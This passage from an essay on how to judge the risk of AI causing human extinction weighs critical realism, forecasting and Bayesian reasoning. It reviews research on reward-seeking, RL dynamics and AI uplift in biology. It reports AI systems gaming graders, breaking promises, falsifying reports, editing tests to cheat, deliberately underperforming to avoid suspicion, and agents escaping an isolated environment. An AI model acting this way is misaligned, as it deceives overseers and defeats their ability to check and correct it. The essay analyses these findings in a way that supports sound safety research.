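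In Bhaskar's scheme, scientists describe what they have observed, propose mechanisms that could have produced it, rule out those that cannot explain all the evidence, identify the mechanism at work, and correct their theory as they learn more. A critical realist might propose that the OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated digital space because training had rewarded them for finishing tasks by any available means, or because the barrier was faulty. The critical realist would then look for evidence that only one of these explanations can account for.

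Retroduction can fail if nobody thinks of the right mechanism, or if several mechanisms explain the evidence equally well. Bhaskar held that people can still choose rationally between theories, an ability he called judgemental rationality, even though all knowledge is fallible.

Bhaskar's followers admit that he did little to develop judgemental rationality. In Isaksen et al., Ruth Groff said that it was at first "simply an assertion". She thought Bhaskar meant it as a reply to readers of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn who believed Kuhn had shown that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution have no common ground on which to argue. Jamie Morgan said that it gets less attention than any other part of critical realism. Robert Isaksen's own criterion for choosing between theories is explanatory power, so the better theory is the one that explains more. Frédéric Vandenberghe accepted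 this for the natural sciences but found it extremely problematic for the social sciences, where he doubts that causal explanation is the main task.

The lack of an agreed criterion matters a great deal for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares can explain why some systems cheat on coding tasks, and Barnett and his co-authors can explain why most systems are helpful. To choose between them by explanatory power, people must first agree on which facts most need explaining. Even then, the winning side would have shown only that it understands present systems better. That would be a reason to take its forecasts more seriously, but a good explanation of how something works now can be a poor guide to what it will become.

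Groff also thought it an open question whether any particular field makes progress, and wasn't sure that political science gets closer to the truth. The extinction claim depends on politics as much as on computer science, so this doubt applies to it too.

### Ignorance and an unsettled world

A critical realist who has identified the right mechanism may still be unable to predict what will happen. Al-Amoudi (2023), in *Ontological unpredictability*, distinguishes two reasons for this. The first is ignorance. An observer who doesn't know that a die is rigged to land nearly always on six will predict the throws badly, but will do much better on finding out. The second, Al-Amoudi thinks, is that the world has not yet settled some outcomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody could work out exactly how many people would accept a vaccine, because people think for themselves and had not yet made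 up their minds.

Al-Amoudi's other example is less convincing. He argues that nobody could have predicted whether inventing a vaccine was possible at all, because invention is creative. But whether a vaccine can work against a particular virus depends on biology, and presumably did so before anyone tried to make one. It was still unsettled whether researchers would find one, and how soon. The same distinction applies to finding a reliable way to control very capable AI. Whether such a method exists may already be settled, though nobody knows the answer, but whether companies will find it in time and pay to use it depends on decisions people have yet to make.

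Research can reduce ignorance about AI systems, but it can't reveal decisions that nobody has made yet. Anyone who accepts Al-Amoudi's distinction therefore has a reason to avoid extreme confidence about 2100, unless they think the outcome will be the same whatever people decide. Some pessimists think so, at least once a powerful enough AI exists, and so do optimists who think AI could never become dangerous. Both groups need a separate argument that human choices won't matter.

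In practice it is hard to tell the two kinds of unpredictability apart. In *Praxis, Politics and the Future*, the political scientist Heikki Patomäki notes that what looks like pure chance may always be due to a factor everyone has missed. Learning more can also make people less confident, if they discover how much they had overlooked. But he points out that events that are unpredictable individually may be predictable as a group. For instance, nobody can say which researcher will make the next advance in AI, but it is fairly safe to predict that a field with so much money and talent will produce some advances.

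### The quarrel over prediction

Critical realists disagree about how much they can predict. In his early books, Bhaskar argued for a radical asymmetry between explanation and prediction. Scientists can explain a past event by working out which mechanisms combined to produce it, but they can't predict a future event in an open system this way because they don't know which mechanisms will combine. If this is right, a critical realist could understand AI very well and still be unable to predict what it will be like in 2100.

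Bhaskar later softened this position, as Patomäki shows. By 1986 he was writing that well-grounded explanations of future events are rare, which implies that they are possible. In 1993 he described the future as a "shaped possibility of becoming", in which some outcomes are closer and more likely than others.

Other critical realists have gone further. The planning researcher Petter Næss argued that people who design cities and roads have to predict roughly what effect their plans will have, and that they succeed. He thinks that societies are partly closed, and that their rough regularities reflect real probabilities in the world. The economist Tony Lawson had called such patterns "demi-regularities", which hold only for the most part, in some places and for some time. One of his examples was that women look after children more often than men do. Fleetwood, in *The Critical Realist Conception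 of Open and Closed Systems*, defended the older view against such critics. He argued that "open" and "closed" were never meant to describe systems, only whether events follow one another regularly.

Næss has the stronger case here, at least about short-range forecasts. Even the solar system, the usual example of a naturally closed system, is closed only to a degree. Patomäki points out that passing stars disturb its comets and that the paths of asteroids are partly chaotic. Astronomers can still predict where the asteroid 2024 YR4 will be in 2032, because the disturbances are small over a few years. The weather is a far more open system, and forecasts of it are still useful for about a week ahead.

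It is much more doubtful that such examples support forecasts about AI in 2100. Patomäki lists four circumstances in which the usual method of prediction fails: the system is too complex, the system is too large, the period is too long, or random events have a large effect on the outcome. All four seem to apply to the future of AI. Næss's argument shows that critical realism permits predictions, but it does not show that critical realists can forecast AI in 2100.

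Douglas Porpora (2023) argues in *Do Realists Predict?* that critical realists have no special problem with predicting events and simply attach less importance to it than positivists do. Al-Amoudi describes the more modest predictions Porpora has in mind as "tendential", meaning educated guesses, based on familiarity with the mechanisms involved, about what might happen if nobody does anything to change course. Al-Amoudi would replace scientists' usual qualifier, "other things being equal", with "unless we do something about it".

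The conditional warnings about AI are tendential predictions, so if a warning fails because somebody acted on it, the failure doesn't count against the people who issued it. But the extinction claim is unconditional. Anyone who estimates its probability also has to judge what people will do about the danger and whether their efforts will work. Porpora's kind of prediction deliberately leaves those judgments out.

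### Patomäki's scenarios

Patomäki has also tried to forecast what people will do. In his 2008 book *The Political Economy of Global Security*, he compared the present with the decades before the First World War. He saw rising inequality, unstable finance and rivalry between great powers in both periods, and argued that similar mechanisms caused them. He used these mechanisms to build several scenarios for the first half of the twenty-first century.

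The political scientist Lars Skålnes objected that Patomäki's position was inconsistent. If social systems are open, Skålnes argued, the future is too open for anyone to construct scenarios, and Patomäki could construct his only by relying on theories that treat societies as closed. Anyone who insists on openness therefore risks "sawing off the closed system branch on which we all sit". Skålnes also asked what the scenarios were, if not predictions.

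Patomäki (2010), in *Exploring Possible, Likely and Desirable Global Futures*, replied that the objection works only if every system must be either open or closed, and all real systems lie somewhere between. A completely open society would have no lasting institutions, and anything could happen next. In real societies, institutions and habits last for decades and make some futures more likely than others. A scenario describes a possibility that present structures contain, and people can argue about how probable it is.

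This answers the charge of contradiction. It doesn't show that societies are closed enough for forecasts that reach forty years ahead, and Patomäki offers no way to measure how closed they are. He can only make the forecasts and see how they fare, which he set out to do. He ranked the scenarios from most to least likely:

| Rank | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B2 | Limited wars and economic crises give rise to a movement that reforms global institutions |
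| 2 | C1 | A catastrophe due to global warming leads to reform |
| 3 | A | Rivalry between great powers builds towards a global military catastrophe |
| 4 | C2 | A smaller state or a group uses weapons of mass destruction, and reform follows |
| 5 | C3 | Rivalry between great powers ends in a major catastrophe, and radical change follows |
| 6 | B1 | People learn from long experience and reform institutions without a catastrophe |

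Scenario A has three versions, each with a different economic background to the rivalry. Patomäki thought slow and uneven growth was the most likely, an American economic collapse the next most likely, and a worldwide boom the least likely. The only figure he gave was for a possibility outside the table, a less than 10% chance that the world would carry on much as before for forty years.

Patomäki soon used two large events, the financial crisis of 2008–9 and the election of Barack Obama, to revise the ranking. He applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising credences, which compares how likely the new evidence would be if a scenario were coming true with how likely it would be if it were not. Obama's speeches suggested that he would lead the world away from scenario A, and his administration was withdrawing troops from Iraq and pressing for talks on disarmament. But it was also raising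 military spending by 4%, fighting on in Afghanistan, and keeping the national security doctrine largely unchanged. He judged that these policies were about as likely if scenario A were coming true as if it were not, and if anything slightly more likely.

Patomäki judged the financial crisis similarly. Scenario B2 requires crises to produce a movement for reform, and this one had not. Governments had responded separately and built no new global institutions. He concluded that the crisis had brought scenario A closer, but not B2. He still ranked B2 first, but he now ranked A above C1 and thought a few more such events would move A to the top.

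Patomäki says that if Obama's policies were about equally compatible with scenario A and its absence, the election made A more likely, because the world was already moving that way. This is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is equally likely either way should not change the probability of A. Patomäki may still have been right to raise that probability, but for a different reason, such as another year of rivalry without reform. He should then have asked how likely such a year was with and without A. He also lists only two alternatives to A, that the world muddles through or that one of the B scenarios comes first, and omits C1, which he had originally ranked second.

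A deeper problem is that, without numbers, the ranking isn't enough to work out whether new evidence should change which scenario seems more likely. Suppose an event occurs that is twice as likely under A as under B2. If their probabilities were 20% and 30% beforehand, A overtakes B2. If they were 10% and 50%, A remains far behind, even though the original ranking is the same. Patomäki's scenarios also overlap, since both A and B2 include limited wars, which makes it even harder to turn the ranking into probabilities. He admits that he has no numerical starting values and uses the theorem as a rough guide.

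Even so, the combination improves on either method alone. The causal analysis gave Patomäki his reason to think that American military spending bears on the chance of a world war decades later, and Bayes' theorem made it harder for him to count everything that fits his favourite scenario as support for it. He also said that he would have to revise his account of the underlying mechanisms if global reforms came quickly without further crises, or if decades passed with no great change.

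He also made a prediction with an earlier date. If the economy recovered by 2011 and governments went back to their old ways, he expected an even bigger crash in the late 2010s or early 2020s. A severe slump did come in 2020, but it was set off by a pandemic, not the financial bubble he had been describing. His supporters could say that he got the date right, but for a critical realist, critics who say he got the cause wrong have the better case, because the forecast was supposed to follow from the mechanism.

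Another critic, Anna Leander, worried that scenarios backed by the authority of science would narrow people's sense of what is possible. Patomäki answered that people who avoid studying the future still make assumptions about it, and that those assumptions are worse because they are unstated. His answer also applies to people who refuse to estimate the risk from AI. They still invest, regulate or do nothing, and each of these choices makes sense only if they assume something about how large the risk is.

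### The extinction claim as a tendency

A critical realist would start by replacing the extinction claim with claims about tendencies. For each tendency, they must identify a mechanism, the conditions that trigger it, and the forces that counteract it. The table lists these for the two broad paths to catastrophe, loss of control and deliberate misuse, and for the tendency that optimists such as Barnett and his co-authors rely on.

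| Mechanism | What sets it off | What counteracts it |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives AI systems goals that their developers did not intend, and capable systems pursue them against people's wishes | Systems that can plan over long periods, act in the world and get round restrictions | Better training, monitoring, limits on what systems may do, agreements to slow down |
| AI gives more people the means to kill on a huge scale | Systems that can help design a pathogen, and someone who wants to use one | Safeguards in the systems, control of laboratory supplies, vaccines and surveillance |
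| Engineers find and fix dangerous faults as they appear | Faults that show themselves early, and companies that lose money by them | Systems that hide their faults, and competition that rewards speed over care |

Laying the claims out this way makes the dispute easier to investigate, because people who disagree about 2100 can look for evidence today on whether training produces unintended goals, or whether monitoring catches them. It also makes clear that the optimists are relying on a mechanism, which may fail to operate just as the dangerous ones may.

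Critical realism doesn't remove the ambiguity in saying that AI would "cause" extinction. The philosopher J. L. Mackie discussed a house fire that started with a short circuit. The fire also needed oxygen, something flammable, and the absence of a good sprinkler system. We blame the short circuit because we take oxygen for granted, but if a fire started in a factory that excludes oxygen, we would blame the oxygen. Bhaskar replied that the cause is whatever really tipped the balance. If a terrorist group used AI to design a deadly pathogen, people who take terrorists for granted would blame the AI, while others would do the reverse. Both sides could accept the second row of the table as a description of what happened.

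The new wording also makes the claim much harder to refute. If people are alive in 2100, the original extinction claim is false, but all three tendency claims could still be true. Retreating from "AI will kill everyone" to "AI tends towards killing everyone" is legitimate only if the person says beforehand what they expect to hold the tendency back, so that others can check whether it did.

Good evidence for a tendency also doesn't establish how often it prevails. Electricians know how a short circuit starts a fire, but most short circuits don't burn a house down. An insurer can't work out how many do from knowledge of wiring and has to count fires instead, but in the case of AI there is nothing comparable to count.

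The risk depends heavily on the missing figure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the dangerous tendencies in the table are real, and that each year until 2100 there is the same small chance that they overcome everything holding them back and kill everyone. If that chance is one in 100,000 a year, the chance of extinction by 2100 is less than 0.1%. If it is one in 1,000, the chance by 2100 is about 7%, and if it is one in 100, slightly more than half. The mechanism is the same in all three cases, and extinction is unlikely in any given year. A researcher who understood the mechanism perfectly, but not the strength of the forces against it, could not tell which case we are in.

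## What experiments on present AI systems show about future ones

Researchers cannot run an experiment on human extinction, but they can now study some of the conditions that the extinction claim depends on. For people to lose control of AI and die out as a result, AI systems must become capable of killing everyone, they must acquire goals that lead them to do it, safeguards must fail, and the harm must leave no survivors. If a terrorist group used AI to kill everyone, the harmful goals would be the group's own, but the other conditions would be the same.

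Splitting the claim also gives a way to estimate its probability. The chance that all four conditions hold is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later one, given those before it. For loss of control, suppose there is an 80% chance that capable enough systems exist by 2100, a 30% chance that some of them then acquire harmful goals, a 30% chance that safeguards then fail, and a 20% chance that nobody survives. With these invented figures, the chance of extinction by this path is about 1.4%. If an experiment persuaded someone to double their figure for harmful goals, their total would double to about 2.9%.

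This arithmetic is easy to misuse. The figure for safeguards has to apply to a system capable of killing everyone, not to one of today's. The result also depends on how many steps people divide the claim into. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a total of only 35%, and the same multiplication lowers the probability of an optimist's story about how people will keep AI safe.

| Condition | What people can study now | What remains out of reach |
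|---|---|---|
| Systems become capable enough | What present systems can do, and how much they help people | Whether any system will be able to overpower humanity |
| They acquire harmful goals | How training shapes what present systems pursue | The goals of systems built by later methods |
| Safeguards fail | How present safeguards hold against present systems | How any safeguard holds against a far stronger system |
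| The harm is total | The effects of particular weapons and diseases | Whether anyone would survive a deliberate attack that combined them |

### Whether models learn to please the grader

Some of the best recent evidence about goals concerns reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores its attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A model can earn high scores because it does what its developers want, or because it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which is true.

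Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the habit of following the grader "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example: a user asked a model for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 when stray text alongside the request indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers.

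Examples like this are suggestive, but a model that finds a grader's wishes in its instructions may suspect a test and adjust its behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed what the model believed, in the sense of what it treated as true when it answered and acted. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers and trained the model on them. The documents described what the grader and other parties wanted but never how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

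The researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The conflict between the two parties was essential because, in early trials with only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader in those trials might have been trying to please its users.

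The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed that tool to finish. They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
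|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in a task that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator. The team also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests and four stages of training, the models sided more and more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the others.

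This is evidence that training can give a model aims its developers did not intend, and that more training can strengthen them. Barnett and his co-authors had asked for this kind of evidence about how training shapes an AI. The result could easily have been the opposite, so it gives the pessimists' theory some real support. It doesn't support the claim that such aims will be alien, though, since people also aim for whatever is tested when their pay or grades depend on it.

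A model that wants to please a grader is also very different from one that would kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current task, and argues that similar motives are about as plausible but carry different risks. A model that cares only about its current task has little reason to plan a takeover over several years, but one that wants to secure its rewards permanently might have such a reason. The o3 experiment can't distinguish between these motives.

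### Other explanations for the o3 result

The late version might have absorbed the fake documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chance to recall them. Højmark and colleagues checked these explanations and several others, and judged that none accounted for the results. In support of their view, no similar change appeared in the conflicts that didn't involve the grader, where a general improvement in learning from documents might also have shown up. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the early version already leaned towards the grader and was indifferent between the other parties, better learning alone would strengthen its preference for the grader and leave its other preferences near zero.

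Their method did fairly well on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please a user, one to please a grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, although on three of four tests the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, also supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in one, compared with 33 in the same model without that training, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2.

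All the evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, on mostly short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (2026), tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after similar training, but did not find the effect.

This failure is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model might mean only that the set-up was poor. Even so, the failure is a reason not to assume that o3 is typical. Replication attempts seem to be rare in this field. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, 2026) found none that cited an independent check of its central claim.

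### A theory of what training favours

The o3 experiment showed that reward-seeking grew but did not show why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a mathematical framework for explaining such changes by quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team tested the framework on several training set-ups. It predicts, for example, that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

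An example makes the prediction plausible. If a model trains on 1,000 tasks of the same kind, a trick that suits those tasks can earn a reward 1,000 times, as often as the general strategy of working out what the grader will score highly. If the 1,000 tasks are split evenly among 100 kinds, a trick that suits one kind can earn a reward only 10 times, while the general strategy can still earn one every time.

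*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial frequency can be offset by multiplying the variety of the training by a roughly constant factor.

Like the o3 experiment, this work bears on whether systems will acquire harmful goals. If the theory is right, it is more useful than another test of an existing model, because it predicts what should happen under training that nobody has tried. But the o3 result does not confirm it. Højmark and colleagues followed one training run and didn't compare more varied training with less. Reward-seeking could have grown because training went on longer, or because the model got better at working out how graders operate. A fairer test would hold the amount of computing fixed, change only the variety of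 tasks, and state the expected result beforehand.

### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

Governments and AI companies have worried that AI could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy.

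The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants got objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

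The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. The panel greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, and it expected a benefit from AI that did not appear in this measure.

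The models may still have helped. With only nine successes, the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Other measures pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

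The trial is evidence about whether AI is capable enough to help someone cause a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about later models, and how much weaker depends on what held the participants back. For DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could fix this, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology tools released since the trial make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at using the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although the work includes judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

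But some of the difficulty came from the manual work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. If manual skill was the main obstacle, a cleverer model may not help much more unless it can go beyond written advice, by guiding people through a camera or controlling laboratory equipment. The trial doesn't show which obstacle mattered most, so we can't tell how long its result will hold. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

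Even a large benefit would not have come close to establishing the extinction claim. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process from start to finish. Producing a known, harmless virus is also much easier than designing a pathogen that would kill everyone.

### The case that present evidence carries over

Engineers learn about large aircraft by testing small models in wind tunnels. This works because they know which conditions in the tunnel must match those in flight, including the ratio of the air's inertia to its viscosity. Inferences from present AI systems to future ones are similar. If developers keep training models by rewarding high scores, and that kind of training made o3 follow its grader, it may do the same to o3's successors. A critical realist would say that the tendency will persist as long as the mechanism that produces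 it does.

There is already some evidence that it has persisted. Højmark and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic, which monitored the internal workings of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled, the monitor found signs that the model was tracking a grader, even though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. They also cite the testing organisation METR, which caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. A model can be aware of a grader without wanting to please it, and can cheat out of narrow habit. But anyone who had predicted from o3 that later models would show such behaviour would have been right.

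Experiments on present AI systems support predictions about future ones most strongly over one or two generations of models, when the methods have changed little and researchers can soon check the prediction. People who expect engineers to fix faults as they appear also rely on future systems resembling present ones, because a repair to today's system is useful for tomorrow's only if the two are alike. They can't consistently dismiss every worrying experiment by saying that future systems will be different.

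Højmark and colleagues also extrapolate a trend. They expect reward-seeking to grow because companies are expanding reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising when they are being trained or tested. Identifying causes gives their forecast more support than extending a line on a graph would. But a gap of 78 points can't grow beyond 100, and a model that always followed its grader would have more of the same trait, not a new and more dangerous one. Companies can also change how they train models once they know about the problem. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the experiment does not measure how much such training would have reduced the effect.

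### The case that it does not

Nobody yet knows what an AI system must have in common with a much stronger one for a result on the first to hold for the second. A researcher who had studied only chatbots trained to imitate human text would have had little reason to expect how reinforcement learning later changed them. Developers have the rest of the century to replace today's methods. *Apollo Update May 2026*, a newsletter from Apollo Research, says the organisation now prioritises research on how trends in training shape behaviour over tests of current models, because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The persistence of grader-tracking suggests that this is too strong if it means the tests are no guide at all. But a company whose business is testing AI models has little reason to play down what its tests can do, so the admission deserves some weight.

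A more serious difficulty would remain even if training methods never changed. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes situations in which an AI could succeed in acting against people from those in which it could not. Researchers test AI where it could not succeed, because a failure there does limited damage. But the risk of extinction depends on how a system behaves when it could succeed, and nobody can test that safely. Good behaviour before that point is consistent with both good aims and hidden bad ones.

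The o3 experiment is a small example of how good behaviour can mislead. When both versions believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. Anyone who ran only that test would have concluded that further training had made the model more honest. Testing the model under the opposite belief showed how much its honesty depended on the reward.

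Navaie argues that a pass on a safety test may itself be evidence of deception. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a pass can raise the chance of hidden danger and still be evidence that the model is safe. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a model is safe, a 30% chance that it is openly dangerous, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous but hides it. If only an openly dangerous model would fail the test, a pass raises the chance of hidden danger from 10% to about 14%, but it also raises the chance that the model is safe from 60% to about 86%.

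Even without deception, tests can't easily rule out rare failures. If a model passes 300 independent tests with no failures, its developers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time, and only in situations like the ones they tested. Navaie contrasts this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, and a general-purpose system may face situations too varied for any finite set of tests to cover.

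Changing a model's beliefs is a promising way around part of this problem, because researchers can see how a model acts when it thinks its circumstances are different, without putting it in a position to do harm. In principle, they could make a model believe it had escaped all human control. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that the method will keep working. A more capable model might recognise that the belief had been planted and hide how it would otherwise act, and the models people most need to test are the most likely to notice.

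The two sides of this argument are partly making claims about different conditions. Evidence about what AI can do should be easier to keep up to date than evidence about its goals, because researchers can repeat a trial like Hong's whenever a stronger model appears. Models can also deceive researchers in ability tests. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that obtained the answers to a task without permission and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But a system's goals are harder to establish, since its behaviour when weak may not reveal what it would do with power. The o3 result is therefore a good reason to expect unintended aims in the next few generations of models trained in similar ways, but a much weaker reason to expect murderous ones in 2100. The friendly behaviour of today's chatbots is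 just as weak a reason to expect far more powerful systems to be safe.

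## The Bayesian account: a probability for an event without precedent

Experiments on present AI systems can make human extinction by 2100 seem more or less likely without settling whether it will happen. Bayesians express a person's confidence in such a claim as a probability, called a credence. Someone whose credence in extinction by 2100 is 3% is as confident of it as of drawing a black ball at random from an urn of 3 black balls and 97 white ones. Bayesians also have an exact rule for how far new evidence should change a credence. But the rule only revises a credence that a person already has, and people disagree about what credence to start with for an event that has never happened.

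### Coherent credences

Bayesians require credences to be coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability. For example, a person's credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 100%. The best-known argument for this requirement concerns bets and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose someone is 10% confident that a company will release a new AI model this year and 95% confident that it won't. If they think a bet is fair when its price matches their credence, they will pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the model comes out, and 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They will spend $1.05 and get back $1, whatever the company does. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book". Nobody can make one against a person who bets according to coherent credences.

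A bet on the extinction claim would make no sense, because nobody could collect the winnings. Defenders of the argument usually treat the lost money as a sign of a mistake that exists even if nobody offers the bet. The person values the two tickets together at $1.05 when they are worth exactly $1.

Coherence also limits how people can expect their credences to change. A person's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone puts the extinction claim at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and says such an attack would raise their credence to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to today's credence, ten times the one in a million they stated. The person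 may be understating their current credence or overestimating how much the attack would raise it.

Two people with coherent credences can still disagree about almost everything. One may have a credence of 0.0001% in the extinction claim and the other 99%. As long as each assigns the remaining probability to the claim being false, the Dutch book argument gives neither a reason to change their credence.

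### Bayes' theorem and the prior

Bayes' theorem is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 3% corresponds to odds of 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32. When new evidence arrives, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To see why the rule works, imagine 10,000 possible worlds, 300 of which are heading for extinction. Suppose the evidence appears in 60% of those 300 worlds and 20% of the other 9,700, so the likelihood ratio is 3. That makes 180 doomed worlds and 1,940 safe ones with the evidence. Someone who sees it must be in one of these 2,120 worlds, about 8.5% of which are doomed. The evidence has tripled the odds of extinction, from 300:9,700 to 180:1,940.

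A person who starts at 0.38% and sees the same evidence ends up at only about 1.1%. The two starting points were the median estimates of superforecasters and AI experts in a 2022 tournament, according to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The table shows how both people's estimates change with more evidence, assuming each new piece is independent of the others and has a likelihood ratio of 3.

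| | Starts at 0.38% | Starts at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds at the start | 1 to 262 | 1 to 32 |
| Credence after one piece of evidence | 1.1% | 8.5% |
| Credence after five pieces | 48% | 88% |
| Credence after ten pieces | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Likelihood ratio needed to reach even odds | 262 | 32 |

The second person's odds stay about 8 times the first person's in every row, because both people multiply their odds by the same number. But the gap between their probabilities grows from less than 3 percentage points to about 40 before it closes. So two people can update correctly on the same evidence and still seem, for a while, to disagree more.

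Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 262 is very hard to find, because it must have had less than a 0.4% chance of appearing in a world that survives. Several weaker pieces of evidence can together be as strong, but only if they are independent. If thirty newspapers report that OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated digital space, their reports count as one piece of evidence. By the averaging rule, a coherent person who starts at 0.38% must also give at most a 0.76% chance to being at 50% or higher on any later date.

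The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the prior, and Bayes' theorem doesn't supply one. Some Bayesians have looked for a rule that does. The oldest is to divide credence equally between possibilities when nothing favours any of them. But the answer depends on how people list the possibilities. The prior that AI kills everyone is 50% if the only other option is that it doesn't, but a third if the other options are that AI rules over the survivors or stays under human control. Other Bayesians accept that the choice of prior is partly personal and hope that evidence will eventually make it unimportant.

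### Why more evidence may not bring agreement

Some theorems seem to support this hope. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people agree about which outcomes are impossible, and both keep updating on the same endless stream of evidence, they should expect their predictions to converge. In the table, the two people almost agree after ten pieces of evidence.

But the theorem gives no timescale for agreement, and people have to form a view about AI while the evidence is still limited. If strong and independent evidence arrives once every ten years, the two people in the table will still hold very different probabilities in the 2070s.

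The table also uses the same likelihood ratio for both people, but in practice people often disagree about what the evidence means. One person may think a breakout like that of the OpenAI agents is three times as likely in a world heading for extinction, because it shows that safeguards fail. Another may think it is half as likely there, because a world that gets early warnings has time to fix its mistakes. If the first person started at 3% and the second at 0.38%, they are now at 8.5% and 0.19%. The ratio between their odds has grown from 8 to about 49, and neither has broken a Bayesian rule. A long series of such incidents would drive them further apart unless they also learned which of them was right about warnings.

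Bayesians could in principle study how companies and governments have responded to earlier accidents, and use the results to revise their likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is an opinion about how the world works, so a critical realist's research into mechanisms is useful to a Bayesian too, and is much better evidence for the ratio than a feeling that an incident was alarming.

### Whether an estimate has anything behind it

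Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk mostly reflect what people believed before they started forecasting, because there is so little evidence to change their minds. They argue that these prior beliefs also lack adequate support. A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count similar past cases, derive a number from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust their judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three methods fail for extinction risk.

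Counting works if there is a suitable reference class, a set of past cases from which to estimate a frequency. A motor insurer can use accidents among similar drivers, and choosing different data might change the result by about 20%. People have suggested reference classes for AI too, including the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of them contains a case of anyone building a superintelligent machine or losing control of one.

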